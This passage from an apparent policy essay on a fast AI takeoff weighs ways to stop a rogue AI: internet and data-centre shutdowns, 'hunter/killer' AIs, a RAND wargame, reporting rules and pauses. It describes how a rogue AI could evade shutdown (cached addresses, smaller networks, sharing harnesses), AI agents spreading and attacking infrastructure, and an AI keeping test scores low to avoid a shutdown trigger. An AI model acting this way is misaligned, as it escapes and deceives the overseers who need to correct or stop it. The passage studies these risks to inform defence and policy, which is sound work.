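- The largest network companies could stop announcing routes, the directions that tell data how to cross the internet. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks.
- The United States could shut down the root of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of its 12 operators have their headquarters there. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI that had saved the numerical addresses wouldn't need them.
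- Governments could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and about 600 cables, some still planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it.

A partial internet shutdown would slow the copying of an AI's weights much more than the sharing of harnesses or messages. Over a satellite link carrying one megabit a second, a copy would need 11 days to send the 119-gigabyte weights of Qwen3.5-122B but only 80 seconds to send a ten-megabyte harness, and short messages would hardly slow down. The shutdown could keep the number of copies from growing, but existing copies could still share plans and better harnesses. People would then have to find and remove those copies without using the internet to coordinate.

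Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they are still highly speculative. A hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could hijack.

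An AI sent to hunt down copies of a rogue AI might need a lot of freedom to beat an unrestrained opponent. Restrictions that kept the hunter under control could also make it fail. If its makers built it from the same weights as the rogue AI, it might share the fault that caused the problem. It would also need the internet to reach infected machines, so a government that used it couldn't shut the network down first.

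Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and planning with other countries matter more. This is persuasive for the extreme case he chose, an AI that has spread across the world and can survive without human maintenance. There is less reason for pessimism about today's leading models, which depend on specialised chips, cooling and a lot of power. Vermeer left out cutting the power to particular data centres because it is a local measure, but he says authorities might prefer it where they can identify the target. In three of the four cases of a sudden jump, the improved copies are all in known data centres.

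### An attack with no known attacker

Nobody can tell which data centre to switch off without first knowing that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise on this problem that Vermeer helped organise. RAND ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. Current and former government officials took 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere took the rest. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

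In the game's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were reported around the world, and nobody knew who was behind the one in Los Angeles. The players had to decide how to respond, whether to shut down digital systems, and how to prevent another attack.

Their answers depended on whom they blamed:

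- If China had done it, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI had done it by itself, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The United States couldn't easily prepare to fight China while asking it for help, so the players couldn't fully commit to any of these plans until they knew who was responsible. They could still agree on steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

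In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and they didn't communicate or reveal what they wanted. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this point. They wished they had prepared targeted shutdown switches, backups for essential services, secure communications and a private channel to Beijing.

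RAND assumed the one-week delay for its scenario rather than estimating how long attribution would take, but the figure is plausible. In the real attack on Hugging Face, nine days passed between the first system failure at OpenAI and the day Hugging Face locked the agents out, even though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. If the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow fivefold in a week. If it doubled every day, it would grow 128-fold.

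### A year, a month or a day

How much a delay of a week matters depends on the length of the takeoff. In this comparison, the clock starts when AI matches the best human AI researchers and stops at superintelligence. The table assumes that nobody has prepared anything, and its entries are rough judgements:

| Response | Time needed | Takeoff of a year | Takeoff of a month | Takeoff of a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
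| New laws or treaties | Often years | Probably too late | Too late | Too late |
| An outside assessment like METR's at Anthropic | About 12 weeks | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Finding out who is behind an attack | Days to weeks | In time | Perhaps in time | Too late |
| Returning to an older model | Minutes to hours after the decision | In time | In time | Only if staff notice and decide within hours |
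| Cutting power to known data centres | Hours to days without a plan | In time | In time | Probably too late |
| Removing every hidden copy | Months, if it is possible at all | Doubtful | Too late | Too late |

Even in the year-long case, progress is fastest at the end, so an assessment that takes 12 weeks could describe an AI that the company has already replaced with a much more capable one.

In a month-long takeoff, a government could use powers it already had but would not have time to debate new ones. It would need to know where the large data centres are, whom to call at each one, and who has the authority to order a shutdown. These preparations are fairly cheap and would also be useful in a year-long takeoff.

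If takeoff lasted a day, people would have almost no time to meet and decide what to do. Only automatic measures would be fast enough, such as software that stops a training run when a model's test scores rise unexpectedly, or a network with no physical connection to the outside. But if the software raised a false alarm on 1% of days, it would stop the company's research three or four times a year, and the staff might turn it off. An AI that was already good at deception could also keep its scores low to avoid triggering a shutdown.

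However quickly a shutdown happens, it also has to last until people understand what went wrong. OpenAI's one-day pause in July didn't stop its agents from setting up a new message board.

### Reports, speed limits and pauses

Several proposals would slow a fast takeoff or make it visible earlier. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Shrinking generation times would be a warning that progress might soon become much faster.

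Companies would have to report their generation times often. Suppose a company's last three rounds took 90, 60 and 40 days. If each later round is also a third shorter than the one before, all the remaining rounds will take a total of only 80 days. A regulator who gets a report every three months might not receive another until those rounds were over. Reports of generation times would also miss a takeoff like the one Byrnes expects, where most of the improvement happens in a single training run. A company that improves its harness every day and its base model twice a year has no single generation time, so it would have to report each loop separately.

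Ord also lists stronger restrictions that might be justified, without working out the details. They include a limit on how much AI's abilities may rise each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels of ability, and bans on some kinds of self-improvement.

His own discussion of how to measure intelligence shows why a speed limit would be hard to write. A chess player's Elo rating rises by a fixed number of points each time the odds of beating a given opponent are multiplied by a fixed amount. A program that goes from 2,000 to 2,100 has improved by 5% in Elo points, but its odds of winning have risen by 78%. A limit of 10% a month would allow this improvement if it were measured in Elo points, but not if it were measured in odds. Similarly, an AI that goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability gains less than one percentage point but makes a tenth as many mistakes.

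A regulator could avoid some of this by limiting something easier to measure, such as the computing power a company uses for automated research. But better software gets more out of the same chips, so this limit would do the least to slow a software-only intelligence explosion, the kind most likely to be fast.

**Pauses** don't need such a precise scale, because a regulator can require one when a model gains a specific ability, such as being able to do all of a company's AI research. A pause would give people time to test a model before it helped to build the next one. The main objection is that a pause at one company lets its rivals catch up, including any that ignore the rules. It would also stop the company's AI from pulling further ahead of uncontrolled copies, which don't obey regulators. This matters less if the copies have too few chips to improve much, which a pause of a few months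 would not change. Rival companies and governments are the bigger problem, because a pause that covers them requires an agreement and a way to check that everyone is keeping it.

Bans on particular methods have a similar weakness. For example, a government could forbid AI from changing its successor's training code without human approval. But if AI wrote thousands of changes a day, the reviewers might approve changes they didn't understand.

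### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, 22 researchers argued that governments should start preparing before anyone knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and warned that once one begins, "the window for action may close" (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for work that led to modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). It also includes Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, so the warning isn't fully independent of the forecasting models it relies on.

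Chan and colleagues want governments to do three things:

- **See what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is improving. Outside inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear power plants.
- **Be able to slow it down.** Governments would prepare ways to pause particular work in data centres, limit how fast abilities rise, and check that other countries are keeping to an agreement.
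- **Prepare for the effects.** This includes emergency plans, war games and better defences against biological attacks.

The warning is weakest on how soon it would be too late to switch the AI off. In one calculation, Chan and colleagues find that progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. But they set λ, the exponent on research labour in Jones's equation, to 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work, twice as many equally productive researchers would only double the pace, so a λ of 1.4 requires each researcher to become more productive as others join. With the exponent of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden use, and the same returns to research, progress would take about three years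 to become ten times as fast.

The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the jump in research labour when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues say the evidence is mixed, especially on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process. They add that AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give society more time.

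If the takeoff takes a year or more, governments could probably still send inspectors or order a pause after it began, though their chance to intervene would shrink as it continued. But they would need to know it was happening, and the first signs would appear inside a company. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that even invited outsiders may be unable to publish most of what they learn, which is a good argument for giving inspectors a legal right to report to the government.

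Chan and colleagues also point out that their proposals could do harm. A government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except its favourite. Slowing research would also delay medical treatments and other benefits. These are good reasons to limit the powers in advance and let courts review them, but weaker reasons to wait before granting them, because a government that writes the rules during a crisis is less likely to include such protections.

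Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in the RAND study *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer not to restrict the pace. They want the United States to become resilient enough to get through the arrival of advanced AI however it happens. The forum post *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defenses able to stop even a superintelligence that tried to do harm would also protect against criminals, hostile governments and misuse of openly available models.

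Unlike inspections and pauses, better defences can work even if nobody notices the takeoff. A water system that engineers can run by hand keeps working whether the AI that attacked it took a year to develop or a day. But engineers can prepare only for attacks they can imagine, and running the water system by hand doesn't remove the copies, which could try something else the next day.
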